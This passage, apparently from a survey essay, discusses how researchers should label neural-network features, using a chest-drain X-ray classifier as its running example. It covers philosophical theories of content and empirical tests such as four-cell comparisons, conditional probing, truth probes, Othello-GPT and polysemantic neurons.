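The other objection is a dilemma. If the recipe covers every representation, then everything represented must be a cluster, which is doubtful for *red*. If it covers only some, the rest need a different theory. Martínez could accept the second option, since he offers his account for simple mental states and the natural kinds they represent. But that would limit the account's use for interpreting networks, since many of the features researchers report are for things like curves and edges.

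### The property that explains the others

Artiga also looks at how the candidates relate to one another, but he relies on explanation instead of clusters. He first uses Millikan's method to list the properties needed to explain the consumer's past success. He then takes the content to be the property on the list that best explains why the others occur together.

His illustration is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that often occurs with inflamed lungs and male infertility. The disease partly explains both of the other conditions, and neither of them explains it. Artiga writes an ordered pair for each case in which one property explains another:

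⟨cystic fibrosis, inflammation⟩, ⟨cystic fibrosis, infertility⟩

The property that comes first in the most pairs has the widest scope, which is one reason to count it as the best explanation. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons that guide them to prey would therefore represent mosquitoes. But real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and none of these explains the presence of the rest. Artiga accepts that the content is then a disjunction of the insects, and adds that "bug" would be roughly accurate.

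To apply Artiga's rule to the X-ray neuron, we hold the neuron's activity fixed and ask what else made the network's answer succeed. This rules out the drain and the bright line, which helped only by activating the neuron. That leaves the collapse and the report of it. The collapse explains the report, not the reverse, because the radiologist saw the collapse and wrote it down. So the neuron represents *collapsed lung*, and the rule settles a choice that Millikan's theory had left open. In the second network, which learned from records of drain insertions, the insertion explains the record, so the same rule gives *chest drain*.

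The rule keeps the cause of the lung's collapse off the list, even though that cause explains the collapse, the drain and the report. The network's answer would have been equally right whether a burst air sac or a stab wound had caused the collapse. Artiga similarly leaves temperature and air pressure out of his account of how honeybees represent water.

Artiga considers the objection that it seems arbitrary for relations among things outside the network to determine what a neuron inside it represents. He answers that naturalistic theories of content already rely on explanation, and that the property his rule selects helps to explain behaviour. Honeybees, for example, collect a liquid, carry it home and cool the nest by letting it evaporate. If they represent water, that single content helps to explain all these activities. This answer is more convincing for bees than for the X-ray network,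 which does only one thing with a scan and so has much less behaviour for a single content to explain.

### The most shared information

Other theories rely on information alone. Buckner mentions criteria by Rupert, Usher, Eliasmith and Scarantino that don't require perfect correlation, as Dretske's early theory did. The simplest rule of this general kind is that a feature represents the property with which it shares the most information. On the thousand training scans, the feature shared more information with the drain than with the collapse, so by this rule it represents the drain.

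The rule allows for occasional mistakes. If noise in an image sometimes activates the neuron, the drain can still be the property with which it shares the most information, and the activations caused by noise are errors. It is harder to see how a feature could be wrong *systematically*, in response to the same kind of thing every time. Imagine a different thousand scans, of which 300 show a drain, another 100 show a heart monitor's wire, and 600 show neither. The neuron responds to every drain and every wire. It shares these amounts of information with four properties:

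| Property | Information shared with the neuron |
|---|---|
| Wire | 0.14 bits |
| Drain | 0.56 bits |
| Drain or wire | 0.97 bits |
| Thin bright line | 0.97 bits |

The rule therefore counts all 100 responses to wires as correct. A defender of the rule could exclude disjunctions, but *thin bright line* isn't a disjunction and scores just as well. To make the responses to wires count as mistakes, the defender also has to allow only objects in the patient's body, not properties of the image. With both restrictions, the neuron represents drains, and a quarter of its activations are errors.

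But what the neuron represents then depends on the mix of patients in the ward. If 300 patients had wires and 100 had drains, the same neuron would represent wires, and its responses to drains would be the mistakes. The defender could let only the training scans determine the content. A selection-based theory has a reason to treat those scans differently, because they explain why the neuron exists, but a theory based purely on information does not.

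### Where correction would lead

On Buckner's *forward-looking* theory, a representation's content is the property that error-correcting learning would most likely lead it to track better in its environment, if learning changed it at all. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said "Look at the big kitty!" He argues that she was already representing cats, because children who make this mistake predictably learn the difference. If her representation had meant *cat or tiger*, she would have made no mistake, and we couldn't explain her remark by saying that she thought the tiger looked like a cat.

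Buckner argues that a system can notice an error without knowing what its representation will eventually track, because it only has to compare its predictions with what it senses next. For example, someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, she has evidence of a mistake and can give more weight to quacking in future.

Buckner's main model is a network that predicts its own next inputs and is based on the hippocampus, a part of the brain. It has fewer units in the middle than at its input, so it can't store every pattern separately. Prediction errors make it separate patterns that lead to different outcomes, and the shortage of units makes it merge patterns that lead to the same outcome. Buckner quotes the psychologist William James, who asked whether we would be likely to tell coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.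 A network that had only ever encountered collapses together with drains would similarly have no prediction errors to make it separate the two.

An experiment with ravens shows how the theory could guide research. Ravens hide food differently when a rival is watching. Sceptics had argued that the birds might be reacting to the direction of the rival's gaze, without representing that the rival can *see*. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole in order to steal food. The ravens then hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played another raven's sounds, with no rival in view. They hid it as they did when a visible rival was watching. Buckner argues that they had learned a new sign of being seen, so their representation had been about seeing all along. He acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced.

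The X-ray network doesn't fit the theory well, because it learns from labels. Buckner sets such *supervised* networks aside, arguing that whoever provides the labels has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. An interpreter who takes the radiologists' thoughts for granted could still use his rule. Under that rule, the neuron would represent whatever further training would lead it to track, which engineers could investigate by retraining the network.

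**Frozen weights.** Suppose the hospital fixes the weights when it starts to use the network. Buckner thinks a frog that never stops snapping at pellets has no forward-looking content, though its states may have content of a simpler kind. He also thinks we shouldn't assign an agent contents beyond the best discriminations it could learn to make. By that standard, the frozen neuron represents at most a drain or a bright line.

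His definition bases content on the agent's own ability to correct itself. It covers representations that never change, and the engineers could always restart training, but the training program isn't part of the network that the hospital runs. If we exclude that program, the neuron could represent a collapsed lung on the last day of training and only a drain on the first day of use, even though its weights are the same.

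**A feature that training would drop.** Further training might make the network ignore the neuron instead of correcting it. Suppose the engineers resume training on equal numbers of scans with a collapse and a drain, a collapse alone, a drain alone, and neither. As before, let the drain unit's value be +1 for a drain and −1 for no drain, and let the network start by answering 95% or 5% on that basis alone. The average pull on the unit's outgoing weight is

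(0.05 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05) / 4 = −0.45

This pull continues until the weight reaches zero. The corrections to the unit's incoming weights are proportional to its outgoing weight, so they shrink to zero too. If the outgoing weight shrinks fast enough, the unit will still respond to drains at the end, but nothing in the network will use its response.

Buckner considers other ways in which learning might turn out. The child's representation could come to track tigers instead of cats, or it could split in two, and his theory goes by whichever outcome is by far the most likely. A neuron's losing all influence is a different case, because he defines a revision as a change in the pattern of activity itself. His theory therefore seems to give the dropped neuron no forward-looking content. He could reply that the representation was never the single neuron, because representations in his model are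 patterns of activity across a whole layer. A pattern counts as the same representation after learning if it is the closest match to the earlier one, so the layer's pattern could come to track collapses while the drain neuron loses its influence. This reply saves the theory but gives up on assigning content to the neuron.

### Several contents at once

Bergman (2021) argues in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that some representations have no single content. Dretske, Papineau and Shea had suggested something similar but had not argued for it at length. Bergman starts from philosophers' disagreement about what content a theory *should* assign to the frog's state, as well as how to reach that answer. People who want content to make sense of behaviour prefer *fly* or *food*, and people who want it to reflect what the animal can distinguish prefer *small, dark,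 moving thing*. The disagreement has limits, since no one suggests that the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this pattern is that the frog's state has several contents and each side has noticed a different one.

Disagreement among experts can also mean that the answer is hard to find. Shea points out that psychologists dispute whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour, and he thinks a good theory of content would help to settle such questions. In a 2024 paper, Bergman recognises the related difficulty that cognitive scientists regularly assign a single content, which he suggests is a convenient shorthand for a more complicated fact.

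In the 2021 paper, Bergman defends this kind of indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people can still communicate with it. The frog's possible contents are limited in a similar way, forming a scale from things that are easy for the frog to detect to things that are good for it.

By 2024, Bergman had concluded that the two phenomena are probably different. If "tall" were indeterminate in the way the frog's content is, it would have a set of exact contents, such as *at least 179.9 cm*, *at least 180.0 cm* and *at least 180.1 cm*. A sharp boundary would then separate the heights in the set from those outside it, but the word seems to have no such boundary. Making the set itself indeterminate doesn't help, because a word that met the conditions for having the contents P and Q, and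 also for having Q and R, would have all three.

Bergman now proposes two tests for any theory of content, whether or not the theory assigns a single content, so his case no longer depends on vagueness. The theory should account for the contents that people assign (*extensional adequacy*) and for what people use contents to do (*theoretical adequacy*). He says they use contents to set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour, and describe what information a state carries.

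Bergman argues that several contents can serve these purposes better than one. Each content sets its own standard, so a state can be right in one respect and wrong in another. On a drain-only scan, the X-ray neuron would be correct about the drain and mistaken about the collapse. He also suggests attaching a measure to each content, based on Martínez's analysis, to show how well it serves each purpose. The earlier figures allow a simple version for the X-ray neuron:

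| Content | Activations that are correct | Average loss saved by a correct activation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.71 bits |
| Collapsed lung | 95% | 0.93 bits |

The neuron is a more reliable sign of the drain, but its activity is more useful when a collapse is present. A researcher would have reason to label the neuron *drain* when studying how the network processes images, and *collapse* when asking why the network's answers are usually right.

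One objection is that truth is usually all or nothing, so a representation shouldn't be partly correct. Bergman replies that perhaps only language-like representations can be true, and that simpler ones could have a different kind of correctness. A bigger problem for him is that his basic theory also allows *an image on the retina* as a content, and hardly anyone accepts that the frog represents that. He doesn't decide whether to accept such contents or adopt a stricter theory. The same problem arises for the X-ray neuron, because the theory also allows the bright line as its content.

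Bergman thinks that only some representations have several contents. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore dark specks when they follow the pop of an airgun. If its state represented specks, the frog would be getting worse at representing them as it got better at finding food. Bergman therefore thinks the state must have represented flies, or edible things, from the start, though he grants that its content might instead change as the frog learns. More generally, he argues that a state has a more definite content if many signs can produce it and the system can use it in many ways. The X-ray neuron responds to one sign and affects one answer, so it is the kind of simple state that he expects to have several contents.

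### Content as a gloss

Bergman borrows part of his account of scientific practice from the philosopher Frances Egan, who goes further than he does. As Bergman describes her view, content is a practical tool that researchers use to understand a system, not an objective fact about the system's states. The right content to assign to a state depends on which of the system's abilities the researchers want to explain. On this view, the hospital's engineers would be equally right to call the neuron a drain detector when they investigate false alarms in recovering patients and a collapse detector when they explain to doctors how the network finds new cases.

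Shea thinks explanations require content to be more than this. He argues that neuroscientists who know the neural causes of a behaviour still can't fully understand why that activity produces the behaviour unless they treat the activity as being about things in the environment. In the X-ray case, a complete list of weights would let someone calculate every answer, but it wouldn't explain why the false alarms come from patients whose lungs have recovered.

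A defender of Egan's view could answer that this explanation needs only correlations and causes. The neuron responds to drains, doctors leave drains in for a while after the lung recovers, and the network learned from scans in which drains nearly always accompanied collapses. Those facts explain the false alarms whether or not the neuron represents anything. The answer seems right about the false alarms, but it implies that whether the neuron itself made a mistake depends only on which label someone found useful.

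Bergman takes a position between the two. He agrees with Egan that a researcher's purposes determine which one content to mention, but he holds that the state really has all the contents the researcher chooses from. If he is right, an interpreter who labelled the X-ray neuron *broken rib* would be wrong, however useful the label seemed.

### What to write on the label

Interpretability researchers usually give a feature a label of a few words. The answers would lead them to write different things on the label of the drain neuron:

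| Answer | Label | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shea | *Collapsed lung* if the neuron alone determines the answer; *chest drain* if later units combine it with other signs | The steps that follow the neuron |
| Martínez | *Collapsed lung under treatment* | The medical practice that keeps drains and collapses together |
| Artiga | *Collapsed lung* | How the labels in the training data came about |
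| Most shared information | *Chest drain* or *thin bright line*, which tie | Which scans and which kinds of property count |
| Buckner | Whatever further training would lead it to track; *chest drain* or *thin bright line* once the weights are frozen | Whether the system can still correct itself |
| Bergman | *Chest drain* and *collapsed lung*, with a measure for each | Which contents the underlying theory admits |
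| Egan | Whichever label helps | What the interpreter wants to explain |

Someone who sees the neuron labeled only *collapsed lung* would expect it to respond to an untreated collapse, but it doesn't. So even an interpreter who accepts Artiga's answer should add that the neuron was active on every training scan with a drain and on no others.

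## Testing a feature on inputs that have only one of the two properties

A description of when the neuron was active is based on the training scans, and only fifty of those show a drain without a collapsed lung or a collapsed lung without a drain. A better test needs more scans like these. They can come from patients whose lung has healed but who still have the drain, and from patients with a collapsed lung who have just arrived at the hospital and don't have a drain yet.

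### The four-cell test

The engineers sort a fresh set of scans by both properties, which gives a table with four cells, and record the feature's activity in each. They need fresh scans because the network may have picked up accidental details of the ones it trained on. If the feature is simply on or off, its pattern across the cells shows what it responds to:

| The feature responds to | Both | Drain only | Collapse only | Neither |
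|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | active | active | silent | silent |
| Collapse | active | silent | active | silent |
| Either one | active | active | active | silent |
| Only the two together | active | silent | silent | silent |

The rows differ only in the two middle columns.

Real activations vary by degree, so researchers compare averages. Suppose another neuron has an average activity of 0.1 on scans with neither property, 1.6 on drain-only scans, 0.5 on collapse-only scans and 2.0 on scans with both. A drain alone raises the average by 1.5 and a collapse alone raises it by 0.4, so the two effects add up exactly (0.1 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.0). The average on scans with both would be lower than this sum if the neuron responded to either property as strongly as to both, and higher if it responded only when both were present.

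The drain's own effect on this neuron is nearly four times as large as the collapse's, but the two effects look about equal if you don't separate the scans by cell. In the training mix, the neuron's average activation is 1.86 higher on scans with a drain than on scans without one, and 1.75 higher on scans with a collapse than on scans without one.

The test can show less when a cell has few scans. If a feature is inactive on all 25 collapse-only scans, it could still be active on up to 11% of such scans, because a feature with that rate would be inactive on 25 in a row about one time in twenty.

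The four cells also test only the two properties that define them. To tell whether a feature represents the drain or any thin bright line, the engineers need scans with some other thin bright line, such as a heart monitor's wire. Testing whether it represents the radiologist's report of a collapse is harder, because the network receives only pixels, and two identical scans with different reports would produce identical activity. The engineers would have to find scans that radiologists tend to misread, such as those with a fold of skin, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. A feature that was active on the folds that radiologists usually report as collapses, and inactive on other folds, would be tracking the reports.

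### What the feature adds once the drain is known

The same comparison can be put in bits. Let F be the feature, C the collapse and D the drain. The information that the feature carries about the collapse, for someone who already knows whether there is a drain, is

I(F; C | D) = H(C | D) − H(C | D, F)

On the training scans, knowing whether there is a drain leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the collapse. The original neuron is active exactly when there is a drain, so its activity adds 0 bits of information about the collapse once the drain is known. All of the neuron's 0.71 bits about the collapse came through the drain.

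Now suppose a slightly different neuron is active on every drain scan and also on 10 of the 25 collapse-only scans. Its ordinary mutual information with collapse is 0.76 bits, hardly more than 0.71. Its conditional information is 0.046 bits, about a sixth of the 0.286 bits of uncertainty about collapse that remain once the presence of a drain is known. The neuron's sensitivity to untreated collapses is therefore much easier to see in the conditional measure than in the ordinary one.

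Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a practical method in *Conditional Probing*. They train one probe to predict a property from a baseline alone, which here would be the drain label, and another to predict it from the baseline together with the activations. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activations add. This works for a layer with thousands of neurons, where nobody could calculate the entropies from a table of counts.

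The method depends heavily on accurate drain labels. Suppose the labellers missed one drain in ten at random. Some scans marked "no drain" would then show a drain, and 95% of those would have a collapse. The original neuron would be active on them, so it would appear to add 0.15 bits about collapse beyond the drain label, over three times as much as the neuron that does respond to some untreated collapses. The original neuron would add this information only because it detects drains that the labellers missed.

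### Third properties and overpowered probes

Patients with drains tend to be sicker than other patients, so they are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which gives a different kind of image. A feature that is active on drain-only scans and inactive on scans with neither property could be responding to the machine rather than the drain. The engineers can check by making this comparison separately for portable and fixed machines. But each property they add doubles the number of groups, and some groups soon have hardly any scans.

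Engineers can also edit the images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García et al., 2023) used an image generator to erase a collapsed lung from a scan while leaving the drain in place. A classifier trained on scans where the two usually appeared together did much worse on the edited images than on real ones. The edited scan matches the original in machine, patient and posture, which no collection of real drain-only scans could guarantee. But Pérez-García and colleagues found that existing editing methods made unwanted changes, because treatments and diseases also occur together in the images used to train the generator. An edit that faded the drain while erasing the collapse, for example, would spoil the test. They therefore used masks to specify which regions had to change and which had to stay the same.

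A probe with enough capacity can learn to work out the collapse from edges and patches of brightness in the layer, even if no part of the network had combined them, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They gave every distinct word in a text a random tag, so that a probe could score well only by memorising the tags. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on real parts of speech. A simple linear probe and a more powerful one, both applied to the same layer of a language model, identified parts of speech about 97% of the time. After the subtraction, the linear probe scored about 26 percentage points and the more powerful one less than 5.

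Testing a probe with random tags can reveal that it memorises, but not that it computes the collapse from edges, because that computation doesn't depend on memorising. A useful second check is to train the same probe on the same network with its initial random weights, since anything the probe can read there did not come from training the network.

### What networks picked up when either property would do

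The chest drain example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which studied a classifier trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist found drains in about 80% of the test scans labelled as showing a collapsed lung. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with a collapse above a random scan without one, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for collapses without, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

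This four-cell test is incomplete because it compares patients with a collapse who do and don't have a drain, but has no separate cell for patients with a drain and healthy lungs. It also doesn't account for the size of the collapse. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 might have appeared even in a classifier that ignored drains. The study measured the network's answer, so it doesn't show which feature was responsible.

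Missing labels are one reason such gaps in the evidence persist. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2025), Cheplygina and colleagues had people without medical training mark tubes, and collected about 3,500 chest drain annotations for the same public collection. Agreement with experts ranged from moderate to almost perfect, and a detector trained on these annotations also did well when tested against expert labels. Non-experts can therefore fill the missing cells much more cheaply, but given the earlier calculation about missed drains, moderate agreement is a concern if the labels are to be used for conditional probing.

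CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. This fits the earlier calculation that all of the difference in training pressure comes from examples that have only one of the two properties. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) extends this work with a training procedure that favours levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a rare level that separates the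 goal from its proxy comes up more often. In small grid worlds, agents trained this way pursued the proxy less, though not in every case.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents mostly chose the gem, so they seemed to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and concluded that they found the goal through one of the screen's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The label *yellow* was therefore wrong too, or at least too broad. Agents that differed only in the random seed could end up with different preferences.

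These experiments all measured behaviour, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examined networks' internal representations in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* They generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained networks on sets where two of these properties predicted the label equally well. They then froze the networks and trained decoders (probes) on images where the properties varied independently. This is the four-cell test with more than two values for each property. The networks more strongly represented whichever of the two predictive properties a linear decoder could already read more easily from the *untrained* network. Sometimes an easy property even suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. A drain is easier to pick out than the faint edge of a lung, so on this evidence the hospital should expect its feature to be a drain detector.

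Later work suggests that decoder results can mislead when one property is simpler than the other. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several properties of the input equally well. The simple properties still accounted for much more of the activity inside the network than the complicated ones did. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Biases* that standard methods of analysis can therefore miss a complicated property that the network computes well. If a decoder finds a strong trace of the drain and a weak trace of the collapse, the network may still be using both.

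### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

Researchers have sometimes had to relabel a feature after finding inputs that had one property without the other. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. Li and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes, and these accurately read the colour on each square from Othello-GPT. But their linear probes got about one square in five wrong, which suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in some complicated form.

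In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description, in which the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes using the labels *mine*, *theirs* and *empty* were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

The arithmetic shows why the colour labels had looked so bad. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when the product

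m = c × t

is +1. On Black's turns, *m* equals *c*, so *black* and *mine* coincide perfectly. On White's turns, *m* equals −*c*. A linear probe that reads *m* therefore gets the colours right on half of the positions and backwards on the other half, and nothing it could do with that direction alone would improve matters. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply by *t*, which is how Li and colleagues' probes recovered the colours.

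Positions where the two labels differed made up about half of every game. Li and colleagues' data was therefore enough to tell the labels apart, but nobody had sorted the positions by whose turn it was.

### Truth and negation

Probes for truth failed in a similar way. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and presented it as evidence that the model knows when it is lying. Most of the statements were affirmative, such as a sentence naming a country's capital. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind and tested them on negated statements like "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to around chance, and sometimes below it. They pointed out that a probe trained on affirmative statements could just as well be tracking whether a statement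 is both true and free of negation.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses datasets designed to separate truth from probable text. Some pair statements with their negations, and others contain likely or unlikely continuations that are neither true nor false. True affirmative statements tend to be probable text, but negation can reverse this relation, because a false sentence such as "Paris is not in France" still contains words that often appear together. Probes trained on statements and their opposites generalized better to new topics.

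*Truth Is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), explains the earlier failure with two directions in activation space. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from the topic, a statement shifts the activations by about

τ · g + τ · p · h

where *g* is a general truth direction and *h* is one that flips with negation. On affirmative statements the shift is τ(g + h), and a probe trained only on those will learn something like g + h. On negated statements the shift is τ(g − h). The probe's response to it is

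τ · (g + h) · (g − h) = τ · (|g|² − |h|²)

If *g* and *h* are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *h* is longer, the probe labels true statements as false. A probe for *g* alone avoids both problems, and a classifier that used both directions reached about 94% accuracy.

Negation still can't separate some properties from truth. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish *true* from *commonly believed* or *verifiable*. A dataset that could do so would need widely believed falsehoods and little-known facts, and for both, the labelers would have to know more than the people who wrote the model's training text.

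### The cat and car neuron

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the best-known example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same one to represent unrelated things that rarely appear together. If that is right, researchers have to separate these features, often with a sparse autoencoder, before testing them.

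In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata says he now thinks that he and the field misread the evidence. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, he describes opening the familiar grid of images and wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might all show. He decided it was a V shape, because a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. He adds that the network has more than a hundred such neurons for a pose or outline that different objects share.

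A common factor noticed in old examples is only a hypothesis, because any collection of images has many things in common. Support for the new label comes from inputs that nobody used to come up with it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. The Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. The fox is weak evidence because it looks like a cat, but the pool table is stronger evidence because it doesn't look like a cat or a car.

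These examples fall into two of the four cells, those with the V but no cat or car and those with neither. The remaining cell needs a cat or car with no visible V, such as a sleeping cat curled into a ball. If the neuron were active on such an image, the label *V shape* would be incomplete. This test matters more since Cammarata's reported revision of 30 October, which HeadTopics describes as a clarification that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common underlying feature. This could mean that the neuron detects them only by their outline, in which case it should not activate for the curled-up cat. It could also mean that the neuron has some sensitivity to cats and cars as such, in which case the original label was partly right.

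Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and had helped to relabel the Othello features, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he argued that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. The worry applies to a neuron Cammarata describes that detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a sensible extension of the last, and Cammarata counts the result as one job with offshoots. But on a four-cell test for the letters and the phrase, the neuron would be active when either occurs alone, just as a disjunction detector would. The test can't show that the two responses share a history, and a critic may fairly ask whether a shared history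 is enough to make them one meaning.

Cammarata's headline figures also depend on how loosely one defines "one thing". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He says the figures change with the threshold for counting weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines. His 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing 1.7% with 90%, which thezvi warns against, but "one main meaning" may still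 be an easier standard than the one he used in 2023.

A more demanding approach is to write the label down and test predictions made from it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

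Random text is a weak test, though. On the thousand X-rays, the label *collapsed lung* predicts the drain neuron's activity correctly 950 times, which is also 95%. All of the label's errors are in the other fifty scans, which a random sample will mostly miss. A stricter test would compare each description with its closest alternatives, on inputs chosen because the descriptions lead to different predictions. Rare responses are another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues conclude that some neurons really are polysemantic, including one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Nanda raises this kind of objection in the Hindustan Times, arguing that making sense of some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

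### When the neuron responds to a drain alone

Suppose the hospital tests hundreds of scans in each of the four cells, rules out the portable machine as the cause, and checks the labels. It finds that the neuron is active whenever there is a drain, whatever the state of the lung. The engineers have established what the neuron responds to, but they may still call its activity a mistake when the patient has a healthy lung.

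What a detector responds to can differ from what it is meant to detect. Burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, while an alcohol fire, which produces very little smoke, may not. The four-cell test would show that the alarm responds to smoke rather than fire, but people still call its response to toast a false alarm because its purpose is to warn of fires. Similarly, if the drain neuron's function is to detect collapsed lungs, its activation on a scan with a drain but no collapsed lung is a false alarm. Testing more scans of this kind would only measure how often it gives false alarms.

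So the same result can support different conclusions under different selection-based theories. On Neander's theory, the test nearly settles what the feature represents when the proxy merely accompanies the target, as the hospital logo did. On Millikan's theory, the feature can still represent *collapse*, and its responses to the proxy alone count as errors. The same dispute applies to the V-shape neuron. If the neuron survived training in InceptionV1 because pointed outlines helped to identify cats and cars, someone who follows Millikan could accept all of Cammarata's observations and still say that the neuron misrepresents the pool table.

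Inputs can also be a poor guide to what a neuron contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics, passwords and the Gospels, because the name that connects them appears only in the neuron's effect on the output.

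## Testing how the network uses the feature

A neuron's effects can reveal something that its inputs don't, as with the Llama neuron that promotes the word "John". A neuron can also have no effects. The spare neuron that the engineers added to the X-ray network was active on the same 500 scans as the drain neuron, but its outgoing weight stayed at zero. The four-cell test gives the same result for both neurons, and a probe could detect the drain from either. But only the drain neuron affects the network's output, so only it can help explain a false alarm.

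To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation while the network runs and measure the effect on later layers. This change, called an *intervention*, can show that the later layers respond to the feature, and sometimes whether they use it as a sign of a drain or of a collapsed lung.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns philosophers' requirements for representation into experiments. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

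- *information*: the activations carry information about the property;
- *use*: the system uses that information to perform its task;
- *misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks for different theories, not as a definition.

The test for information is a probe that succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on. Its average loss sets a lower limit on the information in the activations:

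I(F; X) ≥ H(X) − average loss

For the thousand X-rays, H(drain) is 1 bit. If a probe for drains has an average loss of 0.2 bits on similar new scans, then the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about drains.

To test whether a network uses its information about a property, Harding defines an *ablate* intervention. It must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows how the rest of the network reads the layer. It must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties about the same, which she calls the *control condition*. If the network's output then gets worse in a way that fits the property, the network was using the information. For example, a language model that continues "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about whether the subject is singular, it should give each about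 50%. If it switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have changed something other than that information.

The test for misrepresentation uses an input that the network got wrong. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. She alters the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without disturbing other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word.

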